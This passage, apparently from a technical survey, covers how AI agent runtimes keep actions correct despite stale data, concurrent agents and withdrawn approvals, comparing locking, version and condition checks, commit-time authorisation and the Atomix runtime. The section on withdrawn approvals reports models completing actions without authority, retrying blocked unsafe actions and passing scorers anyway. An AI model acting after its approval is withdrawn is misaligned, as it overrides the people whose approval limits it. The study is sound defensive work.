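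Any kind of input can go stale. The purchasing agent in *When AI Agents Commit* relies on stock levels, a supplier's certificate, the company's spending policy and a manager's approval. The certificate is the hardest to check because its issuer can revoke it without changing the file, so comparing the file with the copy the agent read would not reveal the revocation.

Staging and human review both lengthen the delay between preparation and commit. If a price changes once an hour on average, at random times, it has a 28% chance of changing during a 20-minute review.

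### Two agents and one order

Suppose a customer asks a shop to cancel a $60 order, while someone else in the household asks the shop to change the delivery address. A different agent handles each request.

1. At 10:00, the first agent reads the order, which is open.
2. At 10:01, the second agent reads it too.
3. At 10:02, the first agent marks the order as cancelled and refunds $60.
4. At 10:03, the second agent saves the new address. Its tool writes back the whole record, including the old status, "open".
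5. The warehouse ships the order.

The customer now has both the goods and the refund. If either agent had finished before the other started, the order would have ended up cancelled. Database researchers call overlapping transactions serializable if the result matches what running them one at a time, in some sequence, would have produced. The two agents' transactions were not serializable, because the result matches neither sequence.

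A tool that saved only the address would have prevented this loss, but agents can also conflict when they write to different places. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded such a case on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. One agent was replacing a faulty version of three services while another was creating a trial copy of one of them, using whatever version that service was running. The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy was left on the faulty version, ready to receive live traffic at the next release.

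### Locking while a model thinks

Databases often prevent such conflicts with two-phase locking, which is unrelated to two-phase commit. A transaction takes a shared lock on each record before reading it and an exclusive lock before changing it, and keeps all its locks until it commits. Several transactions can hold shared locks on the same record, but only one can hold an exclusive lock.

In the order example, both agents could take a shared lock. Each would then need an exclusive lock, which the other's shared lock blocks, so neither could continue. The system would have to break this deadlock by undoing one agent's work and restarting it. Taking an exclusive lock at the start avoids the deadlock, but every other change to the order has to wait while the model runs and, as in two-phase commit, while a reviewer decides.

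Agents also tend to read far more than they need, such as a whole folder or every service in a cluster, and each read adds a lock. The CoAgent team ran ten pairs of conflicting tasks, ten times each. With locking, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run and finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after the other. With no coordination, they were about 1.5 times as fast, but only 13% of the runs ended correctly.

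### Optimistic checking

Optimistic checking uses no locks while the agent works. The runtime records which version of each item the agent read and keeps the agent's changes private. At commit, it checks whether those versions are still current. If they are, it releases the changes; otherwise, it discards them and the agent starts again.

A database transaction that restarts loses only milliseconds of work, but an agent may lose minutes. In the CoAgent tests, optimistic checking caused 0.95 restarts per run. It was slightly slower than running the agents one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens. The tests used only pairs of tasks designed to conflict, so both methods would probably perform better on ordinary work, where most agents never touch the same records.

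CoAgent tries to keep the work agents have already done. It fixes an order for the agents at the start. When one agent changes something that a later one has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the affected part. In the Kubernetes case, the second agent corrected the version of its trial copy and kept everything else. Across all ten pairs, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In five of 100 runs, though, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered. The method also depends on undoing changes that happen in the wrong order, so CoAgent holds back payments and external emails until every earlier agent has committed.

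An operator can't lock an airline's records or ask the airline to notify the operator's agents. But the runtime can still apply the optimistic idea to a single action by checking the facts behind it just before sending it.

### Version checks and condition checks

A version check rejects the action if anything in the record has changed, while a condition check rejects it only if the change invalidates the reason for acting. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a defective product when the limit is £100.

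| Change before the refund goes out | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Rejects | Updates the name and allows the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | Rejects | Allows the refund |
| The limit falls to £50 | Rejects | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Rejects | Blocks the refund |
| Staff correct the record to "not defective" | Rejects | Sends the agent back to plan again |

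The condition check requires someone to write down every condition that matters. The team's system, ATR, handled all 15 scripted cases correctly, but developers had supplied the conditions and no language model took part. When the team randomly removed the link to the one decisive condition in 5% of cases, ATR allowed an invalid action in 5.05% of cases. The check gives no protection when a condition has been left out, whereas a version check needs no list and would still detect a change to the record.

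### What the commit-guard tests measured

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 infrastructure operations such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role. They paired harmful changes with harmless ones. In one test, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. Before it acts, the harmful change sets the validation result to "failed", while the harmless one alters only an audit field. Both advance the snapshot's version number from 17 to 18.

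The team ran the operations on a real PostgreSQL database while a second program made its change at the worst possible moment. They tested each guard on 3,520 scripted decisions, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change.

| Guard | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Safe actions blocked, share of harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% |
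| Reject if anything in the system changed | 0% | 100% |
| Version check on the record | 0% | 80% |
| Condition check on the record | 0% | 0% |

The 80% figure reflects the benchmark's design more than version checks in general. A version check blocks a safe action exactly when a harmless change touches the record the agent read, and the benchmark's designers chose how often that happened. In a separate test with randomly timed changes and 16 busy writers, the version check blocked safe actions in 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and in 45.5% when 70% were. An operator therefore gains much more from a condition check if its records constantly receive trivial updates.

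The condition check's perfect score also covers only the conditions its designers had declared. When they added five hazards outside that list, the check let all five through. The version check stopped the three that altered the record itself but missed the two that happened elsewhere in the database, such as a new job that had started to use a file the agent was about to delete.

Adding "no job uses this file" to the condition caught jobs that had already registered, but missed one that was registering at the same moment. The check became reliable only when the program registering a job and the program deleting the file both had to lock the file's record first. The lock lasted milliseconds because the agent had finished thinking before it requested the deletion. Locking only after the agent has decided what to do seems the best use of locks for agents on systems the operator controls.

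The runtime should supply the version number, as with idempotency keys, because models sometimes write the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues compared a guard that used the number recorded by the runtime with one that used the number the model wrote in its request. The guard using the runtime's number allowed no unsafe writes, while the other allowed them in 4.9% of decisions. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

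A blocked agent may try again. Small open models retried an unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks when the block message gave only the fact that the version had changed and a possibly outdated reading. The rate was 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value. Stronger models may do better with the vaguer message.

### What an approval has to cover

An agent can lose permission to change a record even if the record stays the same. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), an agent prepares a software deployment, and the owner then withdraws the only approval. The software and its destination haven't changed, so a version check on them passes and the deployment goes ahead.

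Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorisation, requires the following to hold at the moment the action takes effect:

- The approval is still live and covers this exact action.
- The facts it depended on are still true.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- The request matches the approved action in its target, operation and contents.
- Nobody has cancelled the part of the task that produced the request.

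All of this evidence has to belong to the same approval. Suppose a support ticket is at version 8, and a manager has approved version 7 and version 8 separately, then withdrawn the approval for version 8. If a program checked for a live approval and then for any approval matching the current version, both checks would pass, although no live approval covers version 8.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories, all since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, the product still relied on an approval after a change that should have invalidated it. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the user hadn't seen or on a different machine. Checking for stale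 facts would not have prevented those 12; the product had to compare the approved action with the one it was about to perform. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the proportions may differ for other products.

### Models that learn of a withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents stop when their authority changes during a task. Five models had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorised action.

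| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's API refused the others. Some failures without a signal were unavoidable because the agent had no way to see the change in 22 of the 36 cases. In the other 14, an ordinary reading would have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed eight of them without authority, and Gemma completed 13. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

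Notifying the model of a change works only if the model gets another turn before the action. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, shows the model the current state when the model requests a write, waits for a person to approve, and then performs the write without checking again. In 23 test runs where the facts changed during that wait, all 28 writes went through without authority. Santos-Grueiro added a check at the moment of writing, which blocked all 28 writes in the matching runs.

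Ordinary benchmark scores can miss these failures. On three tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, four of the models made changes after losing their approval but still got full marks, because the official scorer checks only the final database.

### MemTX and unsettled beliefs

An agent may also act on a note in its own memory that nobody has verified. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, propose that agents commit or drop such notes before making an irreversible call. For example, if a support agent notes that an order qualifies for a refund, the note starts as tentative, and MemTX blocks the refund until the agent commits or drops it. Before a note is committed, MemTX checks its source, its validity period and any conflicting notes.

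For transactions marked as having outside effects, a stricter rule also requires at least one fully approved belief, but the action need not be based on that belief. The main tests with language models used only the basic rule. Of nine methods tested on 24 simulated refund cases, only MemTX caused no wrong refunds with any of the five models. Because the rule applies to the agent's beliefs, a committed note can still become outdated if the order changes outside the agent's memory.

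### The gap between checking and acting

A final check can guarantee that nothing has changed only if the service checks and acts in one step. Suppose the runtime confirms that a flight still costs $420, and its purchase request reaches the airline 0.3 seconds later. The price can rise in between. If the price changes once an hour on average, it will change during that gap in about one purchase in 12,000, compared with more than one in four during a 20-minute review. Rechecking just before acting is therefore well worth doing, even though it doesn't eliminate the risk. In the randomly timed tests by Zheng and colleagues, checking first and writing separately was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts, while writing with no check was unsafe in 66.0% in one busy setting.

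Those odds hold only if changes happen by chance. Someone who can time a change, or make thousands of attempts, could exploit even a short gap.

The problem is harder when the facts are in different systems. In a test of ATR, the target service checked its own order record in the same step as the refund, but the refund limit was stored elsewhere. When the limit was lowered after ATR's check, the service still accepted the refund in all 100 runs. It refused all 100 when it also checked the version of the policy that set the limit. Atomix, which controls when competing effects may be released, likewise leaves such checks to the application.

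If the approval and the record belong to separate services, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The record's service then uses up the permit in the same step as the write. Santos-Grueiro tested this design, and it refused writes whose approval had disappeared after an earlier check. But like a reservation, a permit remains valid until it expires. If it lasts ten seconds and the owner withdraws approval just after the permit is issued, the action may still happen.

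### Conditional requests

Some services let the caller attach a condition to a request, and they check the condition as they carry out the request. On the web, callers usually do this with the If-Match header. When the caller reads a record, the service returns a tag that changes whenever the record does. The caller sends the tag back in that header with its update, and the service rejects the update if the tag is out of date.

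In the order example, both agents would receive the tag for version 7. The cancellation would succeed and advance the order to version 8. The service would then refuse the address change because it carries the old tag. The second agent would read the order again and find it cancelled.

If-Match and the similar resource version in Kubernetes are both version checks. Amazon's DynamoDB database supports condition expressions, so a program can specify that the address should change only if the order's status is still "open". The change would then go through even if someone had added a note to the order.

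A conditional request detects changes only in what the service checks. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a ticket service that used If-Match accepted every write whose approval had been withdrawn in another system, because the ticket itself hadn't changed. An agent also can't make a request conditional unless the service supports it. To sell a flight this way, an airline would have to accept a request such as "sell this seat only if the total is still $420".

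Conditional requests can also confuse an agent when a reply is lost. If the cancellation succeeds but the reply never arrives, the service will refuse a retry with the old tag because the agent's own first request changed the record. The agent might conclude that someone else changed it. An idempotency key avoids this if the service looks up the key before it compares the tag.

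## A measured comparison of the designs in one agent runtime

Most of the tests described so far used different tasks and failures, so their scores can't rank the designs. The survey *Always-On Agents* found no comparison of rollback mechanisms on a shared benchmark. The closest substitute is a set of experiments on Atomix, a runtime that Mohammadi and colleagues presented in February 2026 and later revised. They built small versions of sagas, Try-Confirm-Cancel, checkpointing, locking and optimistic checking, and compared them with Atomix under injected faults.

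### How Atomix handles a task

Atomix sits between the agent and its tools. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies the resources a call touches and the call's idempotency key, compensating action and class of effect. A transaction then goes through four steps.

1. Execute: the agent makes its calls. Atomix holds back the effects that can wait and lets the others happen at once.
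2. Seal: Atomix fixes the list of resources the transaction has read or changed, so the agent can't add to it.
3. Check the order: Atomix waits until no earlier work is pending on any of those resources.
4. Settle: Atomix commits or aborts, and treats each effect according to its class.

| Class | Example from the trip | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | A local file with the itinerary | Atomix publishes the file | Atomix discards the file |
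| Reversible | The flight and hotel bookings | The bookings stand | Atomix cancels them, and the traveller may lose a fee |
| Irreversible | The confirmation email | Atomix sends the email | Atomix never sends it |

Atomix therefore uses staging for the first and third classes and a saga for the second. Buying a nonrefundable ticket is also irreversible, so Atomix would hold back the purchase, and the agent would have to plan the rest of the trip without a booking reference.

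If a compensating action fails, Atomix retries it up to three times and then logs the effect for a person to deal with. It also labels what each abort left behind. In a test of 600 transactions with a 30% failure rate for compensating actions, 43 left a residue, and Atomix labelled all 600 correctly. In a run without the labelling, it reported 36 unresolved transactions as clean.

### The commit rule

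Each transaction has a number, called its epoch, that gives its place in the order. Each resource has a frontier, the epoch up to which all work on that resource is finished. Writing e(T) for the epoch of transaction T, R(T) for the resources it touched and F(r) for the frontier of resource r, the rule is:

commit(T) ⇒ F(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Suppose one agent is changing the traveller's hotel bookings in epoch 5 while a second agent arranges the trip in epoch 6. The second agent has made all its bookings and is ready to commit.

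| Resource | Frontier | At least 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's flights | 6 | Yes |
| Traveller's car rentals | 6 | Yes |
| Traveller's hotel bookings | 4 | No |

The trip can't commit until the first agent commits or aborts and the hotel frontier reaches 6. Until then, Atomix keeps the email in its queue. The three companies accepted their bookings when the agent made them, so the delay doesn't hide those bookings from other travellers. The rule orders only the agents that use Atomix, so it doesn't apply to the hotel's other guests.

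Atomix relies on the orchestrator to advance the frontiers correctly. In tests, all 200 transactions committed out of order when the team advanced a frontier too early, and all 200 got stuck when the frontier never advanced. An agent that hangs also leaves transactions stuck, so the orchestrator needs timeouts.

### Recovery from injected faults

The first version of the paper reports tests on 30 tasks from each of three benchmarks: WebArena (websites), OSWorld (desktop programs) and τ-bench (retail customer service). Every tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Checkpoint replay, the main competing design, saves a snapshot of the agent's environment, restores it after a fault and tries again. The table gives success rates in percent with 95% confidence intervals.

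| System | Websites | Desktop | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57.2 ± 6.7 | 37.0 ± 8.8 | 53.5 ± 7.7 |
| Checkpoint replay | 53.2 ± 4.3 | 37.1 ± 5.1 | 41.0 ± 6.9 |
| Compensation without retries | 7.8 ± 2.0 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 2.5 |
| No protection | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is large, but it mostly reflects retrying. A task of ten calls has a 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, chance of meeting no fault, so a system that stops at the first fault will almost always fail. In one simulation, allowing a single retry raised Atomix's success rate from 5% to 95%. The commit rule doesn't explain the gap, because in another simulation, of 30 ten-step tasks, a version that retried and compensated but ignored the rule succeeded in 93% of runs, compared with 90% for full Atomix.

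Atomix and checkpoint replay were statistically tied on websites and desktop programs. On retail tasks, Atomix led by 12.5 points. If the two results are independent, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about 2 to 23 points, so the lead may be real. Better recovery from individual faults doesn't explain it, because Atomix recovered from 110 of the 186 faults it retried (59%) and checkpoint replay from 125 of 202 (62%). In a later comparison of 114 runs with a 10% fault rate, the two systems tied.

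Mohammadi and colleagues estimate real fault rates at 1 to 10% and used 30% as a stress test. At a 5% fault rate, Atomix completed five of seven desktop tasks and six of ten website tasks. Unprotected agents completed none, and agents with compensation but no retries completed one desktop task and one website task. These results are encouraging, but the samples are tiny and the test did not include checkpoint replay.

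The faults were also simpler than many real ones. The first version describes lost replies only for the unprotected agents. If the other systems weren't tested with them, their scores are weak evidence of how well they handle unknown outcomes. Atomix's lead narrowed or disappeared in tests with bursts of faults or with duplicate deliveries alone. *UndoBench*, a benchmark for recovery, similarly warns that high scores with one injected fault don't guarantee resilience when failures cascade.

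The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the current ones. Newer models would probably handle more of the visible errors themselves, which would reduce the advantage of any recovery system over an unprotected agent.

### Emails from transactions that failed

Atomix has a clearer advantage with irreversible actions. In the first version's test, 600 runs each included two emails. Atomix released none from aborted transactions, while unprotected agents leaked all 1,200. Checkpoint replay leaked 1,351, because its retries sent 151 emails a second time.

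The revised paper tested more designs on 500 emails that should not have been sent. The emails were part of transactions that failed for one of five reasons: a tool error, a stale read, a timeout, a veto just before the commit, or the choice of a different plan after the agent had tried several in parallel.

| Design | Emails leaked, of 500 | Code needed per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 17 lines |
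| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 | About 50 lines |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 | About 30 lines |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Not comparable |
| Saga | 400 | About 30 lines |
| Optimistic checking | 500 (calculated) | About 15 lines |

Sagas leaked the email in every case except the veto. Checkpoint replay leaked it after tool errors and timeouts, when it restored the snapshot and sent the email again. The figure for optimistic checking follows from its design, which cannot hold an email back.

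The saga's score depends on how the team set it up. If a developer followed the rule of putting irreversible steps last, a tool error earlier in the task would leak nothing. The 400 leaks are a fair measure of sagas whose developers ignore that rule, or of agents that choose their own step order without being given the rule.

Try-Confirm-Cancel did as well as Atomix because the team had written the three handlers it needs for email. In a separate test of parallel plans, Try-Confirm-Cancel had handlers only for database rows. Each of the 200 trials ran four plans at a time, and the three rejected plans each sent an email, for 600 leaks in total. Atomix leaked none. The choice between the two designs therefore seems to be mainly about effort. The prototype's 20 adapters take about 340 lines of code, and Mohammadi and colleagues estimate that the same tools would need about 1,000 with Try-Confirm-Cancel.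 They did not write that code, but projected its length from about 50 lines per tool.

In 20 tasks with three parallel plans each, the rejected plans left 40 files behind under the other systems and none under Atomix. In 300 simulated website trials, the commit rule cut conflicts between plans from 296 to 148, but agents succeeded about as often with it (77.3%) as without it (77.7%).

Atomix can't make two irreversible actions atomic, as Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge, because the second may fail after the first has gone out. The same limit applies to any services that can't prepare. The zero-leak score doesn't show that Atomix can release several emails together, because the test counted only emails from transactions that aborted.

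### Several agents on the same records

To test contention, the team had four agents work on overlapping τ-bench records, with 100 runs per system. Atomix locks a record while an agent reads it, releases the lock while the agent plans, and takes it again to write. If another agent has changed the record in between, Atomix rejects the write and the agent tries again. The team then removed one part of this procedure at a time.

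| Version | Rule violations per run | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full Atomix | 0 | 0 ms |
| Reads not registered | 4.83 | 0 ms |
| Stale writes not rejected | 4.87 | 0 ms |
| One lock for the whole system | 0 | 113 ms |

Both safeguards are evidently necessary, since removing either one caused almost five violations per run. A single lock for the whole system was just as safe but slower, and the delay grew with the number of agents. With 64 agents working on separate records, tasks waited an average of 2.4 seconds, compared with zero for Atomix. When every transaction needed the same records, Atomix's throughput advantage over the single lock fell from 5.1 times to 1.7 times.

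The zero in the last column can mislead because Atomix rejects commits instead of making agents wait. In the simulation, planning was a short pause, 50 milliseconds in the runs with up to 64 agents, so repeating it took almost no time. A real agent has to call the model again, which Lyu and colleagues timed in their CoAgent experiments. In their Kubernetes trial-copy case, two agents took 50.2 seconds one after the other, 53.1 seconds with locks and 63.7 seconds with optimistic checking, which discarded about 32 seconds of one agent's work. They see the same high overhead from locking and optimistic checking in Atomix's measurements.

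Atomix probably also rejects some safe writes because it relies on version checks. In the PostgreSQL tests by Zheng and colleagues, a version check allowed safe completion in 38.1% of all decisions, and a condition check in 74.4%. Atomix can retry after a rejection, so it would lose fewer of these writes, but each retry requires more model calls.

### Faults, conflicts and emails together

Another experiment combined the problems. At a 30% fault rate, 65% of runs ended cleanly with Atomix, 63% with Try-Confirm-Cancel, 62% with optimistic checking and 24% with sagas. The first three results are too close to rank. Sagas did much worse, although they again ran without a rule for holding back irreversible actions.

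The team repeated the experiment with a 10% fault rate and a real model, GPT-4o-mini, planning between the read and the write. They ran each system 30 times.

| Design | Clean runs, of 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 28 | 79–98% |
| Atomix | 27 | 74–97% |
| Saga | 24 | 63–90% |
| Checkpoint replay | 22 | 56–86% |
| One lock for the whole task | 22 | 56–86% |

With so few runs, even the difference between 27 and 22 could be due to chance. Sagas came much closer to the leaders than they did in the simulation, which fits the lower fault rate. An operator whose tools fail in 2% of calls might see almost no difference in success rates. Waiting times differed more, with Atomix waiting 635 milliseconds per run, compared with zero in the simulation, and the single lock waiting 1,651.

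Averages over mixed faults can also hide a specific weakness. In simulations with a 30% fault rate, at least 94% of runs using optimistic checking finished cleanly under four of the five kinds of fault. Under the fifth, duplicate delivery, only 18% did, compared with 12% of runs with no protection. Optimistic checking can detect a changed record, but recognising a repeated request requires an idempotency key.

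### What a wrong adapter does

All of Atomix's results depend on correct adapters. The team introduced four kinds of error and ran 200 trials with each.

| Error in the adapter | Rule violations | Emails leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Lists too many resources | 0 | 0 |
| Lists too few resources | 66 | 0 |
| Gives the wrong effect class | 0 | 17 |
| Omits the compensating action | 0 | 35, with an alert |

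Only the first error is safe, though it makes agents wait unnecessarily. The third does more damage when transactions abort often. In the test with 500 invalid emails, Atomix leaked none when the adapter classed email as irreversible and 300 when it gave the wrong class. Even with the wrong class, Atomix leaked fewer emails than the saga, which leaked 400, but more than checkpoint replay. Since the labels on public tools are often inconsistent about what is reversible, an operator would have to check each class before relying on it.

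Errors also arise because one resource can have several names. A file can have several paths, and a customer can appear under a name or a number. Comparing names directly missed 12 of the 28 pairs of actions that should have conflicted. Atomix's adapters, which convert each name to a standard form, missed none. But the team wrote those adapters knowing the test cases, and a new tool may have aliases that nobody has thought of.

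Atomix can't control calls that bypass its adapters. If an agent has a shell and sends an email with a command-line program, Atomix neither holds nor records the message unless the shell's own adapter catches it. An operator therefore has to remove every route to the tools that bypasses the adapters, and the prototype provides no access control for this. Atomix also can't control an action that a service commits before the adapter has recorded it, and can at best report the result as unresolved.

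Atomix also doesn't check whether a transaction makes sense. It allowed all 22 attempts to commit an invalid result, but none after the team added a check written for the application. For the trip, someone would still have to write the rule that the hotel nights must match the flight dates.

The Atomix prototype runs as a single process. The first version kept its idempotency keys in memory, so a crash could erase them. The revised version includes a test with a database-backed log, in which the team stopped the program 50 times at each of four points. The program never duplicated an effect, but when it stopped before an action had run, the action was lost and someone would have to start it again. Running Atomix across several servers would require a shared, durable record of the frontiers, which the team has not built.

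### SAFEFLOW and evidence from other groups

*SAFEFLOW* (2025) also combines transactions with control over several agents, but it focuses mainly on where information comes from and where it may go. It labels data by source, trustworthiness and confidentiality, and restricts what an agent may do with each kind. Atomix has no such labels, so it would hold an email until the commit and then send it even if the text contained a secret, unless the operator had added a check for that.

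Mohammadi and colleagues regard SAFEFLOW as the strongest transactional alternative, but point out that it requires agents, tools and security labels to follow one common design, whereas Atomix wraps existing tools. SAFEFLOW has its own benchmark, with adversarial, noisy and concurrent conditions. The two systems have not been run in the same test, and the comparison in the Atomix paper relies on published descriptions.

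No outside group appears to have published a rerun of Atomix's experiments. Independent confirmation matters because Mohammadi and colleagues built every competing design themselves. They explain that existing systems lack the hooks for injecting faults, and that adapting those systems could have favoured Atomix. Their own small versions carry a similar risk. For example, their saga had no rule for emails, and their Try-Confirm-Cancel version had no email handler.

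Other researchers have so far assessed Atomix mainly from published material. Lyu and colleagues note that it settles each resource separately, without a proof that the agents' combined work is serializable, and that it doesn't cover facts an agent remembers from earlier in its conversation. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* places Atomix on a scale of consistency guarantees but calls the placement approximate. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) covers 50 agent harnesses and runtimes, also from public reports.

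*Always-On Agents* proposes a common test that would include corrupted state, stale facts, half-finished writes and retries after permission has lapsed. The test would score each system on how often it recovers, how much work it loses and how much recovery costs. Atomix's experiments cover how often it recovers most fully. They show little about the cost of recovery because most of the contention tests replaced the model with a pause, and the model's time is likely to be the largest expense.
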